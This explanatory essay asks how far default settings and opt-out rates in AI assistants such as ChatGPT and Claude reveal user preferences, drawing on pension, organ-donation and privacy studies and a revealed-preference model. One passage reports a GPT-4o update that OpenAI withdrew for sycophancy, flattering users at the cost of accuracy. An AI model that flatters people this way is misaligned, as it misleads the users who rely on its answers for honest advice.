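# What default settings and opt-out rates can reveal about what users want from AI

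## Defaults, opt-outs and the preferences they are meant to measure

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have defaults for their tone of voice, the model (the underlying system that writes the answers), what to remember between conversations, and whether the company may train later models on what the user types. Users can change most of these settings, but many never do. Because the default itself affects which settings people keep, keeping a setting doesn't necessarily mean they like it.

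In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company ships an assistant with a warm persona (the tone and manner in which it answers) on by default. Six months later, 80% of users still have it on, and the product team reports that 80% of users want warmth.

The other 20% make up the *opt-out rate*, the share of people given a default who switch away from it. When the team reads the 80% as a liking for warmth, it is inferring a *revealed preference*, one deduced from what people choose or do. But suppose the company had shipped the same assistant with a neutral persona and left warmth in the settings menu, and 25% of users had turned it on. That 25% is *uptake*, the share who switch on an option that is not the default. The team would then report that a quarter of the same users want warmth. The gap of 55 percentage points is the *default effect*, the change in how many people end up with an option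 when it becomes the default, and it can arise even if users' preferences are the same in both cases.

The team could instead drop the default and make every new user pick a persona before the first conversation, a design known as *active choice*. Or it could survey users about their preferences. These *stated preferences* may differ from what people do. For example, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had restored an older model, GPT-4o, after some paying users said they preferred its warmth, but was now retiring it, with only 0.1% of users still choosing it each day.

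### What comes preset in an AI assistant

ChatGPT starts users on a personality labelled Default, which OpenAI describes as clear and neutral. Users can choose six others from a dropdown under Personalization: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Since December 2025 they have also been able to set traits such as warmth and enthusiasm separately to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, describes the typical chatbot as a single friendly, helpful assistant, chosen from a much wider range of possible characters.

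Figures on how many users keep a default persona are hard to interpret for two reasons, apart from the question of why people keep it. First, users can reject the default without changing the setting. Someone who wants bluntness can type a request for it, and OpenAI notes that instructions given in conversation can adjust or obscure the selected personality. The opt-out rate doesn't count that user. Second, the default persona can change while its label stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company updated the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant on January 22, 2026, to be more conversational, so anyone who stayed on Default got a different persona without selecting one.

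Some ChatGPT users have no alternative to the default model. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of its family, for the Free and Go plans, with no access to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October name GPT-6 Luna for the same plans, but in either case these users can't pick a larger model. They all use the default because they have to, so that 100% rate doesn't show what they like. Users on Plus and higher plans can choose. OpenAI moves those who leave the picker on Latest to new models as they arrive, while those who select GPT-5.6 Sol by name stay with it. These decisions are on a large scale, since OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* puts the product's audience at 1 billion people a week.

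Claude's memory setting has opposite defaults for different customers. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists it as on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans, which are for individuals, and off for Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on. Storing sensitive topics, such as health, religion or politics, is off by default on all these plans. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that memory was off by default when it launched in September 2025. The share of Claude users with memory on would therefore combine people who did not opt out with people who opted in, and it could change over time solely because Anthropic changed the defaults.

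Training on chats is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone". Tom's Guide compared six assistants and found that changing the training setting took less than a minute, but that Meta gives its US users no simple switch, so there can be no comparable opt-out rate for Meta AI in the US. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told existing users that after October 8, 2025 they would have to choose a training setting to keep using Claude. This is close to active choice, but it strictly qualifies only if the switch in the pop-up starts in neither position, because people can click through a form with an answer already filled in.

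Companies have also added AI features to software that people already used for other purposes. A "smart features" setting controls many of Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Drive and Calendar. It is off by default for organisations based in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland or the UK, and on by default everywhere else. An administrator can also decline to set a default. According to an older Google help page, *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, Gmail then shows each user a pop-up to choose for themselves, which is much closer to a true active choice. However, the switch that removes Gemini's summaries and drafts also stops Gmail from passing flight itineraries to the calendar and ends personalised search in Drive, so someone may leave it on for the itineraries rather than for Gemini.

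### Why people keep a default

*The default pull* (Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues, 2012) lists four reasons people can end up with the default, which an observer often cannot tell apart. Switching may take effort, people may not notice the default, they may take it as advice, or they may compare every alternative with it and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion). The 80% in the persona case would mean something different under each explanation.

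**Effort.** To turn Gemini off in Gmail on a computer, Google directs the user to Settings, then "See all settings", then the General tab, then a button for managing the features, then the switch, then Save. ChatGPT's persona menu is shorter. But effort also includes working out what one wants, as Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) point out in *Partitioning Default Effects*, and with seven personalities to try, that is probably the larger part. The *switching cost* is all of this time, attention and effort, measured as the smallest gain that would make switching worthwhile. If effort explains why the 80% stayed, then whatever any of them expected to gain from another persona was less than the switching cost. Some may love the warmth, while others may mildly prefer bluntness, but not enough to open the menu. Where switching takes little effort, this limit on the expected gain is low, and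 the company can at least conclude that few of these users strongly dislike what they have.

Some users keep a default through inattention, because they don't know that other personas exist. Their inaction reveals nothing about their preferences. It doesn't even limit how strongly they might prefer another persona, since a user who would much rather have a blunt assistant keeps the warm default just as a user who adores it does. If the company had made the blunt persona the default, these users would have been counted as wanting that instead. Companies can reduce inattention. Claude, for example, shows a one-time notice the first time it declines to save something because the topic is sensitive, which draws the user's attention to the setting at a moment when it matters. An opt-in rate among people who had seen that notice would be much better evidence of preference than a rate among all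 account holders.

**Advice.** People may keep a default because they reasonably assume that whoever chose it knew something useful. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large US company that began enrolling new staff automatically in its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Many employees kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination very few earlier recruits had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. Users who keep a warm persona because they take it as advice are showing trust in the company's judgement, which may be well placed if the company tested its personas carefully. But when the product team cites the 80% as evidence that warmth was the right choice, its reasoning is circular, because these users kept the persona on the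 assumption that the team had chosen well.

A default can act as a reference point. Once a person treats an option as already theirs, giving it up feels like a loss, and the reasons for keeping it come to mind first. Dinner and colleagues tested this with light bulbs. They asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted 18 bulbs in their renovated home and was offering to swap them for the other kind with no labour charge. Incandescent bulbs cost $9 in total and efficient fluorescent ones $54. Incandescents were chosen by 44% of participants when they were already installed and by 20% when fluorescents were. Participants also wrote down their thoughts before choosing, and they listed more thoughts in favour of the installed bulb and listed them earlier. In a further experiment, the researchers dictated the order of the thoughts. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points among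 people who began with the case for the installed bulb, but by only 7 points, too few to distinguish from chance, among those who began with the case for the other one.

If this is why the 80% stay with the default, they do prefer warmth, in the sense that they would sincerely say so, but the default produced that preference. Given a blunt assistant, some of the same people would have come to value its directness and felt its absence as a loss. The company could not tell from either number which persona to ship. Dinner and colleagues conclude that the right default in such cases depends on predicting which option will leave people better off once they live with it.

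In the light-bulb experiments, ratings of how easy the default was to choose, or of what the contractor seemed to want, did little to explain who kept it once the researchers accounted for people's thoughts. It would be a mistake to apply this result to software, because the contractor in the story is in the room, asks the question and offers to do the work, which leaves hardly any room for inattention and not much for effort. Dinner and colleagues expect the mix of causes to vary with the situation. With a persona menu, no one is there to ask the question, and many users never open the settings page, so inattention and effort are likelier explanations.

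All of this also applies to people who switched. Decision Science News, a blog on research into decision-making, distinguishes the defaults a person encounters when first using a product from "reuse defaults", which govern later use. If a ChatGPT user picks Friendly once, it applies to every later chat. A year later, that user is still getting Friendly by doing nothing, and may have stopped liking it months ago.

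Most people treat accepting a default as weaker evidence of what someone wants than choosing against it. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, showed 120 American adults stories about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate after their parents had set one as the default. When a child chose broccoli over a chocolate default, participants thought the child liked broccoli a lot more than chocolate. When broccoli was the default, they thought the child liked it only a little more, since the parents' recommendation could explain the choice. When a child chose chocolate, the default made no difference, because participants assumed the child wanted chocolate either way.

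The 80% would add very little to the product team's argument that a warm default gives users what they would have picked anyway. The team could reasonably compare warmth to the chocolate in the study, since most people like being treated kindly, and they could well be right. But the study measured what observers infer, and their inferences about chocolate came from what they already believed about children. The team's conclusion would likewise rest on a prior belief about warmth.

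### What "what users want" can mean

Suppose the company dealt with all four causes and learned exactly which persona each user would pick if they could see the options, had a fair idea of what each one does, and could switch without any effort. The company would then know what users would *choose with full attention*. That is one reasonable meaning of "what users want", but there are at least two others.

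People can also ask whether they approve of their own choices. A writer may pick an assistant that praises every draft, enjoy it for a month, and then decide that it would have been better to hear that her third chapter was dull. What she would *endorse on reflection* differs from what she chose, even though nobody misled her or hid any options from her.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The company had been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals, to shape ChatGPT's default personality. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with the assistant change over time. Inattention cannot explain the ratings, since a person who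 clicks a thumb has noticed the answer, but approval in the moment was a poor guide to what people would want from the assistant over a longer period. OpenAI also conceded that one default could not capture every preference among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

What serves users may also differ from what they would choose or approve of. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how a stored preference for short answers affects an assistant's replies to twenty questions whose right answer depends on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. A good assistant lays out the trade-off in such cases. With a neutral memory, the models almost never decided for the user (0–3% of answers). With the preference for brevity stored, a Gemini model named an option without the trade-off in 38% of answers and a DeepSeek model in 33%, though OpenAI's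 Luna did so in only 3%. A user could want short answers, even after careful thought, and still be worse off for having said so. Reflection offers little protection because the user cannot see what the answer left out.

Most of the evidence on AI settings bears on what people would choose with full attention. Opt-out rates are a poor measure of this. Active choice and A/B tests, which randomly give users one of two versions of a product and compare what they do, are better measures. A dashboard of settings doesn't record what people would endorse or what serves them. To learn what they would endorse, researchers have to ask them after they have lived with a setting and had reason to think about it. To learn what serves them, researchers have to measure how their decisions turned out.

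## What pensions, organ donation and privacy settings show about defaults

The product team with the warm persona sees its users under only one default, so it can't tell how many would have stayed with a different one. Researchers studying pensions, organ donation and online privacy have compared people under opposite defaults, sometimes alongside a group with no default. In pensions, they have also followed people for years afterwards.

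### Pensions

Madrian and Shea studied a Fortune 500 company in health care and insurance. Before April 1, 1998, employees who wanted to join its 401(k) had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator, pick a contribution rate and divide the money among nine funds. From that date, the company enrolled new hires automatically unless they declined. It set their contribution at 3% of pay and put it all in a money market fund, a cautious investment much like a savings account. Employees could change either setting at any time. People hired in the previous twelve months still had to sign up if they wanted to join, so Madrian and Shea could compare two groups hired a year apart at the same company.

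At 3 to 15 months in the job, 86% of the automatically enrolled group belonged to the plan, compared with 37% of the earlier group at the same stage, so the default raised membership by 49 percentage points. It had an even larger effect on the details of the plan, as 61% of the new hires had exactly the default contribution rate and fund, compared with about 1% of earlier recruits.

Employees who signed up for themselves had shown no preference for small, safe contributions, which is a reason to doubt that the 61% reflects one. Their most common rate was 6%, and about three-quarters of them contributed 6% or more. They chose 6% partly because the company topped up contributions to that level after a year's service. But even when most of the earlier group were too new to qualify, 30% of those in the plan chose 6% and only 11% chose 3%.

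Some of the new hires would have saved more if the company had not enrolled them automatically. Madrian and Shea calculate that if automatic enrolment had only brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out, about 53% of new hires would have been contributing 3%. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly one new hire in eight would probably have joined anyway at another rate but ended up at 3% because of the default.

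The default even influenced people who never had it. Some longer-serving employees joined the plan only after April 1998. The company hadn't enrolled them, so they had to pick their own funds, yet they were much more likely to pick the money market fund than colleagues who had joined before the change. Inertia can't explain this, so it is especially strong evidence for Madrian and Shea's explanation that employees took the default as advice. The same could happen with AI personas. If ChatGPT users know which personality is the standard one, even those who choose deliberately from the menu may lean towards it, and a count of deliberate choices would then still reflect the default's influence.

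How the figures changed over time depended on what people had to do. Leaving the plan took one simple decision, and almost everyone who left did so in the first month. Membership then held at around 85%. Finding a better rate or fund took some learning, and people kept switching over the first 15 months, when the share of participants at the exact default fell from 92% to 57%. The opt-out rate from those settings would have been 8% if measured after one month and 43% if measured after 15 months.

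Later researchers have estimated a much smaller effect on saving. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early researchers invited readers to do, gives a long-run rise in saving of 2.6% of income, but Choi and colleagues' most complete estimate is 0.6%.

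Much of that shrinkage has nothing to do with preferences. People change jobs, forfeit employer contributions they haven't yet earned, and cash out 42% of their balances when they leave. But the gap also narrowed because employees who weren't automatically enrolled raised their own contributions faster than those who started on the default, which does bear on what people want.

One study of the automatic increases measured the opt-out rate too soon. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler reported in 2013 that about 85% of employees accepted yearly increases when these were the default. Choi and colleagues point out that nearly all of the data ended before the first increase was due, so the 85% included everyone who hadn't opted out in advance. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could see actual contributions, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance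 was higher, at around 60%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, possibly because employees there noticed the dates less.

Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a similar fading in more than 100 US plans and a representative UK panel. Automatic enrolment clearly raised saving at 12 months, but by 36 months the average gain was modest. Choukhmane then built a model of how people save over a lifetime and estimated that a switching cost of about $250 would produce this pattern, less than earlier estimates.

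Choi and colleagues use an earlier version of the model to explain how a $250 switching cost could keep so many people at the default, even with retirement at stake. The employer adds 50 cents for each dollar saved, but workers gain the right to keep that money gradually over two years, and many leave the company before then. A new worker therefore loses little by waiting to join or leave the plan. As workers become entitled to keep more of the employer's money, enrolling becomes worth the effort, and people who started outside the plan join. On this account, a small switching cost produces a large default effect as long as the gain from switching is also small.

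Another account also fits. Madrian and Shea discuss a theory by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin in which people sincerely plan to change their investments tomorrow, then make the same plan the next day, for years. Someone who stays with the default has little to gain from moving in Choukhmane's model but may have a lot to gain in O'Donoghue and Rabin's, so the switching cost no longer limits how dissatisfied they could be.

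An early opt-out rate mostly counts people with a strong reason to switch immediately. The persona team's figure of 80% after six months would be stronger evidence of what users want if the share had levelled off than if it were still falling by a point a week. It would be stronger still if users who started on a neutral persona were gradually switching to a warmer one over the same months, because two groups that start with opposite defaults and end up with the same setting provide fairly good evidence of what they want.

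### Organ donation

Countries use one of two defaults for organ donation after death. Under opt-in, people are donors only if they register, while under opt-out, also called presumed consent, every adult is a donor unless they object. In an online experiment first published in 2003 and described in *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new US state. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% of them agreed. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so physical effort explains little of the gap.

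The default effect is real, though probably smaller than the 40 points found in the original experiment. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Defaults versus framing*, with nearly 500 people in each group. Consent rates were 62.5% under opt-in, 73.5% under opt-out and 69.7% with no default, so the gap between opt-in and opt-out was 11 points.

Johnson and Goldstein treat the 79% as the share of people who would intend to be donors, and use it to weigh the mistakes each default would cause. Opt-out would register some of the other 21% against their wishes, while opt-in would miss many of the 79%. But Johnson and Goldstein also doubt that most people have a settled preference. When Virginia made its residents choose, over 24% declined to state a preference. The experiment allowed only yes or no, so anyone without a view had to come up with one on the spot.

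The gap is much wider in real registers than in either experiment. In the 2003 comparison of 11 European countries, an average of 98% of people in the opt-out countries counted as consenting, compared with about 15% in the opt-in countries. The countries differ in other ways too, but no plausible difference in attitudes to donation is that large.

Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, give a simple model of the gap between donor rates under opt-in and opt-out. In the model, *v* is how much better off a person would be donating than not donating, so it is positive for people who want to donate and negative for those who don't. The effort of declaring a preference is *c*, measured in the same units. Under opt-in, only people with *v* above *c* register. Under opt-out, only people with *v* below −*c* opt out. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people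 whose *v* is at most *x*, the default effect is *F*(*c*) − *F*(−*c*), which is the share of people whose preference, in either direction, is too weak for them to declare it.

The model could explain the whole gap between registers only if 83% of adults cared less about what happens to their organs than about the trouble of declaring a preference. Some people do seem to fit this description, such as the 17% of respondents in a German survey, cited by Felder and Abbasi, who wanted to donate but had never formally said so. Many of the rest probably have no view yet or don't know which rule applies to them, and the register can't distinguish them from people with a mild preference.

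Registration is supposed to lead to donation, but defaults affect donation far less than they affect registration. Johnson and Goldstein compared countries' actual donors from 1991 to 2001. After allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, they found 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, a difference of 16%. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies of countries that switched. They concluded that consent, donation and transplants are all higher under opt-out, but that the default is one factor among many.

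In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies of countries that switched to opt-out wrongly credited the new default with increases that were often already under way as hospitals improved. They estimated the trend and the effect of the switch together for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year under either default. The switch itself was associated with a fall of 1.7%, too small to distinguish from no change. Spain, which has the world's highest donation rate, also fits their argument. It adopted opt-out in 1979, but donations began to climb only ten years later, after it had built a network of transplant coordinators.

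Five countries is a small sample, and Dallacker and colleagues had to leave out 34 others with opt-out laws, mostly because reliable records began too late. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared only six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by an average of 1.2 per million people after a switch, or 7%, which could easily be chance. They rose by about five per million in Argentina and Wales but fell by three per million in England. England, Scotland and the Netherlands all switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants. Comparing them with other countries can correct for that disruption only if it affected all the countries about equally.

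The estimate also changed a lot between drafts. An earlier version of the work, *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2024), used data from 33 countries up to 2019 and found a statistically significant rise of 18% in deceased donors. The evidence is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, at least in some places, but not with one anywhere near as large as the gap between registers.

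Families are one reason for the difference. In Chile, Sweden and Wales, among other countries, doctors need the consent of the next of kin even under opt-out. Dallacker and colleagues point to experiments in which relatives saw presumed consent as a weaker and more ambiguous sign of someone's wishes than an active decision to register. The adults in Liu, McKenzie and Schachner's broccoli study discounted default choices in much the same way. Relatives who are unsure are more likely to refuse. A government can put nearly everyone on the register by changing the law, but families then have weaker evidence of what their relative wanted.

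Opt-out laws may also change behaviour they don't cover, such as donation by living people, who can give a kidney or part of a liver. Güntürkün and colleagues found that these donations fell by 4.6 per million, or 29%, after a switch to opt-out. They think that people hear about near-universal registration and assume that the shortage is over. In their survey, Austrians (opt-out) were less willing than Germans (opt-in) to donate to a friend or a stranger while alive, but equally willing to donate to close family. Felder and Abbasi found almost identical transplant totals under the two defaults in their 26 countries, at 62.4 per million for each. Opt-out countries transplanted more organs from the dead and fewer from the living.

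Keeping the warm persona setting is like staying on the organ donor register. The team cares about the setting as a proxy for other things, such as whether people like the assistant or find its answers useful. 80% of users could keep the setting without either of these improving. A team that tracked only the setting would also miss anything the default changed elsewhere in the product.

### Privacy

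Opt-in and opt-out forms usually differ in both their default and their wording. An opt-in form has an empty box beside "Notify me", while an opt-out form has an empty box beside "Do NOT notify me". Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, separated the two effects by ticking some of the boxes in advance. They asked 277 members of an online research panel whether they would accept invitations to more health surveys. With the usual opt-in form 48.2% accepted, and with the usual opt-out form 96.3% did. When the "Notify me" box was already ticked, 73.8% accepted, and when the "Do NOT notify me" box was already ticked, 69.2% did. With the wording held constant, changing the default shifted acceptance by about 26 points, and the wording accounted for most of the remaining difference between the two usual forms.

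In a second experiment, 235 people from the same panel saw buttons for both yes and no. The default shifted acceptance by about 30 points this time. Negative wording, which had raised acceptance in the first experiment, lowered it by 12 to 18 points.

Chandrashekar and colleagues tried to replicate this second experiment with 1,920 people and found no overall default effect, as 61.1% accepted under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out. But the wording had a large effect. Acceptance was 91.7% with "Notify me" and 28.9% with "Do NOT notify me".

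Misreading is a likely explanation. Just before the buttons, the form asked whether people were interested in hearing about other surveys. Someone who was interested could easily click "Yes", and if the line beneath that question was "Do NOT notify me", the form recorded a refusal. Chandrashekar and colleagues also ran a version about receiving information on organ donation, which few people wanted. The pattern reversed, with 24.9% accepting under positive wording and 64.6% under negative wording. If roughly three-quarters of people answered the negative version as though it were positive, that would account for both results almost exactly. The positive wording therefore gives the clean comparison, and there the default raised acceptance of more surveys from 88.6% to 93.1%. That effect is small, but nearly nine in ten people already accepted under opt-in, so there was little room for a large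 one.

The table sets out the experiments that included a group with no default, using only the positive wording for the surveys.

| People agreeing to… | Default is no | No default | Default is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be an organ donor (Johnson and Goldstein) | 42% | 79% | 82% |
| Be an organ donor (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 62.5% | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Hear about more surveys (Johnson and colleagues) | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
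| Hear about more surveys (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 88.6% | 93.4% | 93.1% |

In every row, the result without a default is closer to the result when the default is yes than when it is no. Most of these people were willing, and a default of "no" lowered the numbers more than a default of "yes" raised them. Madrian and Shea similarly think the largest distortion in pensions came from people who wanted to save but put off joining. If warmth is like this, the 25% uptake in the persona case is further from what users want than the 80% who stayed. But Johnson and colleagues warn that their participants had already volunteered for surveys and were bound to be fairly keen on them. With a persona that most people didn't want, the 80% could be the misleading figure, and the team couldn't tell from either number alone which situation it was in.

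The design of a form can influence people's choices even when there is no default. Apple makes other companies' apps ask iPhone users for permission to "track" them, and users can't put off answering. For its own advertising, Apple uses a prompt that asks about personalised ads, describes their benefits and makes the opt-in button more prominent. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 iPhone users in the US and UK one of the two prompt styles, with the request coming from Apple or from a well-known brand such as Facebook or Nike. With Apple's own style, 25% said they would opt in, compared with 13% for the tracking style, a difference of 12.4 points before rounding.

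Among people who said they liked personalised ads, the gap was wider, at 15.1 points. The tracking prompt also made people 9.2 points more likely to believe that the app would access their location, which the researchers count as a misconception. Some people therefore refused based on a mistaken idea of what they were refusing. Apple's friendlier prompt isn't a neutral measure of what people wanted either, because it gives reasons to say yes.

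The authors state that they received no funding for the study from Meta, which owns Facebook and sells the kind of advertising that Apple's rule restricts. But two of the five work for Meta, and a third has consulted for it. Their interest is a good reason to be cautious about the paper's suggestion that Apple's prompts may distort competition, but a weaker reason to doubt the 12.4 points, which come from a simple random comparison. A more serious limit is that people were answering a survey about what they would do, with none of their own data at stake.

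The same kind of influence can affect AI companies' data settings. Users might well respond differently to OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" switch if it were labelled "Train on my chats", whether it was on or off by default.

### How far this carries over to a persona

In 2019 Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who pick an option from 35% to 65%. The effects varied widely, as Chandrashekar and colleagues note, and were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

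A persona is a consumer choice, so a large effect is a reasonable first guess, but the average may be too high. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite DellaVigna and Linos, who found that published studies of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) report larger effects than the government units that carry them out at scale. On the same scale, the estimated effect in the organ-donation experiment fell from about 1.0 in the original to about 0.3 in the replication.

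Of the three domains, privacy settings are the most like an AI persona. Users can change either one in a minute or less and change it back the next day, and a poor choice usually does them little harm on any one occasion. Pension contributions, by contrast, compound for decades, and people can't try out organ donation and then reconsider. The privacy experiments are therefore the best available guide to the size of the default effect, but they suggest a range of about 5 to 30 percentage points, even when different groups were asked nearly the same question.

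Unlike a persona menu, all the privacy experiments showed people a question and waited for an answer, so inattention should keep more people on a default persona than it kept on a default answer in those experiments.

The other difference is that people can't see what happens to their data after they agree to share it, but they see an AI's persona in every reply. A user who dislikes the tone is reminded of it each day, which should reduce inattention and make the long-run opt-out rate more informative, much as happened in the 401(k) plan.

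Daily experience can also mislead. *Impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly faced the same choice and saw the results. In one condition, the recommended default protected them from rare losses and paid best on average, but it paid slightly less than the alternative on most rounds. People tended to reject it, apparently because they relied on a handful of recent rounds in which the loss hadn't occurred. Similarly, a blunt persona could be a little less pleasant in most conversations but occasionally stop someone from sending a bad business plan to investors. Users who switched away from it would be acting on real experience, but they could still be giving up the assistant that served them better.

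## How much an opt-out rate can tell in theory

The persona team could give some new users a warm assistant by default and others a neutral one, then count how many in each group end up with the warm one. The two percentages would almost certainly differ. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) worked out what one can infer about preferences from two such percentages, and the assumptions this requires.

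Goldin and Reck's running example is an internet company that wants to use customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% when they have to opt out. Customers control their data in both cases, but most seem to object under the first default and not under the second. Goldin and Reck treat the default as a *frame*, a feature of the choice that changes what people choose without changing which option they prefer. The order of a menu can also be a frame.

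### Four assumptions

*Yᵢ*(0) is the option that person *i* would end up with if option 0 were the default, and *Yᵢ*(1) is the option the same person would end up with if option 1 were the default. For the persona team, option 1 is warm and option 0 is neutral, so *Yᵢ*(0) = 1 describes someone who would turn warmth on after starting with a neutral assistant. Each person gets only one default, *Dᵢ*, so the team sees one of the two choices and has to guess the other. The team also can't see *Pᵢ*, the option the person prefers. Goldin and Reck define preferences by how well each option serves the person's aims, whatever those are, so someone can have a preference that no choice reveals.

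A *consistent chooser* would end up with the same option whichever one was the default, so *Yᵢ*(0) = *Yᵢ*(1). The default sways everyone else. Goldin and Reck then make four assumptions, given here with plainer names than theirs:

1. *Stable preferences.* The default does not alter what people prefer: *Pᵢ* is the same whether *Dᵢ* is 0 or 1.
2. *Random assignment.* Chance decides who gets which default: the pair *Yᵢ*(0), *Yᵢ*(1) is statistically independent of *Dᵢ*.
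3. *Consistency.* Consistent choosers get what they prefer: if *Yᵢ*(0) = *Yᵢ*(1), both equal *Pᵢ*.
4. *No contrarians.* Making an option the default never drives anyone away from it: *Yᵢ*(1) ≥ *Yᵢ*(0) for every person.

Under the assumption of stable preferences, something counts as a frame only if it doesn't change what people would rather have. If people choose hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season isn't a frame, because it changes which one they would rather have. A user who would rather have a neutral assistant but can't be bothered to open the menu may be perfectly rational, but the default is still a frame for her because the effort of switching doesn't affect which persona she would rather end up with.

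Consistency is a weaker version of the usual assumption that people prefer what they choose. A default effect refutes the usual assumption, because a swayed user ends up with warm under one default and neutral under the other, and somebody with a single stable preference can't have got what they wanted both times. Goldin and Reck keep the assumption only for consistent choosers, who end up with the same option under either default.

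### From two percentages to a preference

Two possible outcomes under each of two defaults make four kinds of user.

| | Neutral default: ends up neutral | Neutral default: ends up warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm default: ends up neutral** | Consistently neutral | Contrarian |
| **Warm default: ends up warm** | Swayed by the default | Consistently warm |

If there are no contrarians, the top-right cell is empty. Anyone who starts with a neutral assistant and turns warmth on must then be consistently warm, and anyone who starts with a warm assistant and turns warmth off must be consistently neutral. The uptake, *Y*(0), is the share of the neutral-default group who turn warmth on. The opt-out rate is 1 − *Y*(1), where *Y*(1) is the share of the warm-default group who keep warmth on.

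These people come from different groups, but random assignment makes the groups interchangeable, so the team can add the shares together. Consistent choosers make up *Y*(0) + 1 − *Y*(1) of all users. The remaining share, *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), is the default effect, which under these assumptions is also the share of users whom the default sways. By the consistency assumption, the share of consistent choosers who prefer option 1 is

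*Y*(0) / (*Y*(0) + 1 − *Y*(1)).

In the privacy example, 40% of customers would share their data under either policy and 35% would refuse under either. So 75% are consistent, and about 53% of those (40/75) favour sharing. The company can calculate this even though it can't tell which of the customers who kept their default are consistent.

Suppose the persona team runs its experiment. When warmth is the default, 80% of users keep it, as before. When neutral is the default, 12% switch to warm, rather than the 25% imagined earlier. Then 12% of users are consistently warm and 20% are consistently neutral, so 32% are consistent. Of these, 12/32, or 37.5%, prefer warmth. Most of the people who would act on a preference therefore want the neutral assistant, even though 80% of users kept the warm one when it was the default.

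With the earlier figure of 25%, the answer would have been 25/45, or 56%, a majority for warmth. The 80% is the same in both cases. The team can tell which way consistent choosers lean just by checking whether more people switch to warmth when it is off than switch away from it when it is on.

A company that ships one default can't make that check. If it has only shipped the warm assistant and 20% of users switched to neutral, it knows that at most 80% prefer warmth. It can't set a minimum, because the same 80% would stay if they all preferred the warm persona or if none of them did and they had never opened the menu. If it had only shipped the neutral assistant and 12% switched to warm, it would know that at least 12% prefer warmth, but it couldn't set a maximum.

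So data from one default can show that most users prefer the alternative, but it can't show that most prefer the default. If 60% of users had turned warmth off, the team would know that most preferred neutral without needing a second group. However many users kept warmth on, the team couldn't conclude from that alone that most preferred it.

### The users whom the default sways

With results from both defaults, the team can put limits on the share of all users who prefer option 1. That share is the 12% who are consistently warm, plus however many of the swayed 68% would rather have warmth. The total could be anywhere from 12%, if none of them would, to 80%, if all of them would. In general, the share lies between *Y*(0) and *Y*(1), the two percentages the team started with.

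A bigger experiment would not narrow the range from 12% to 80%, because that range comes from people whose preferences can't be inferred from their choices. It would only reduce the sampling error on the 37.5%, which would be about five points either way with 1,000 users in each group.

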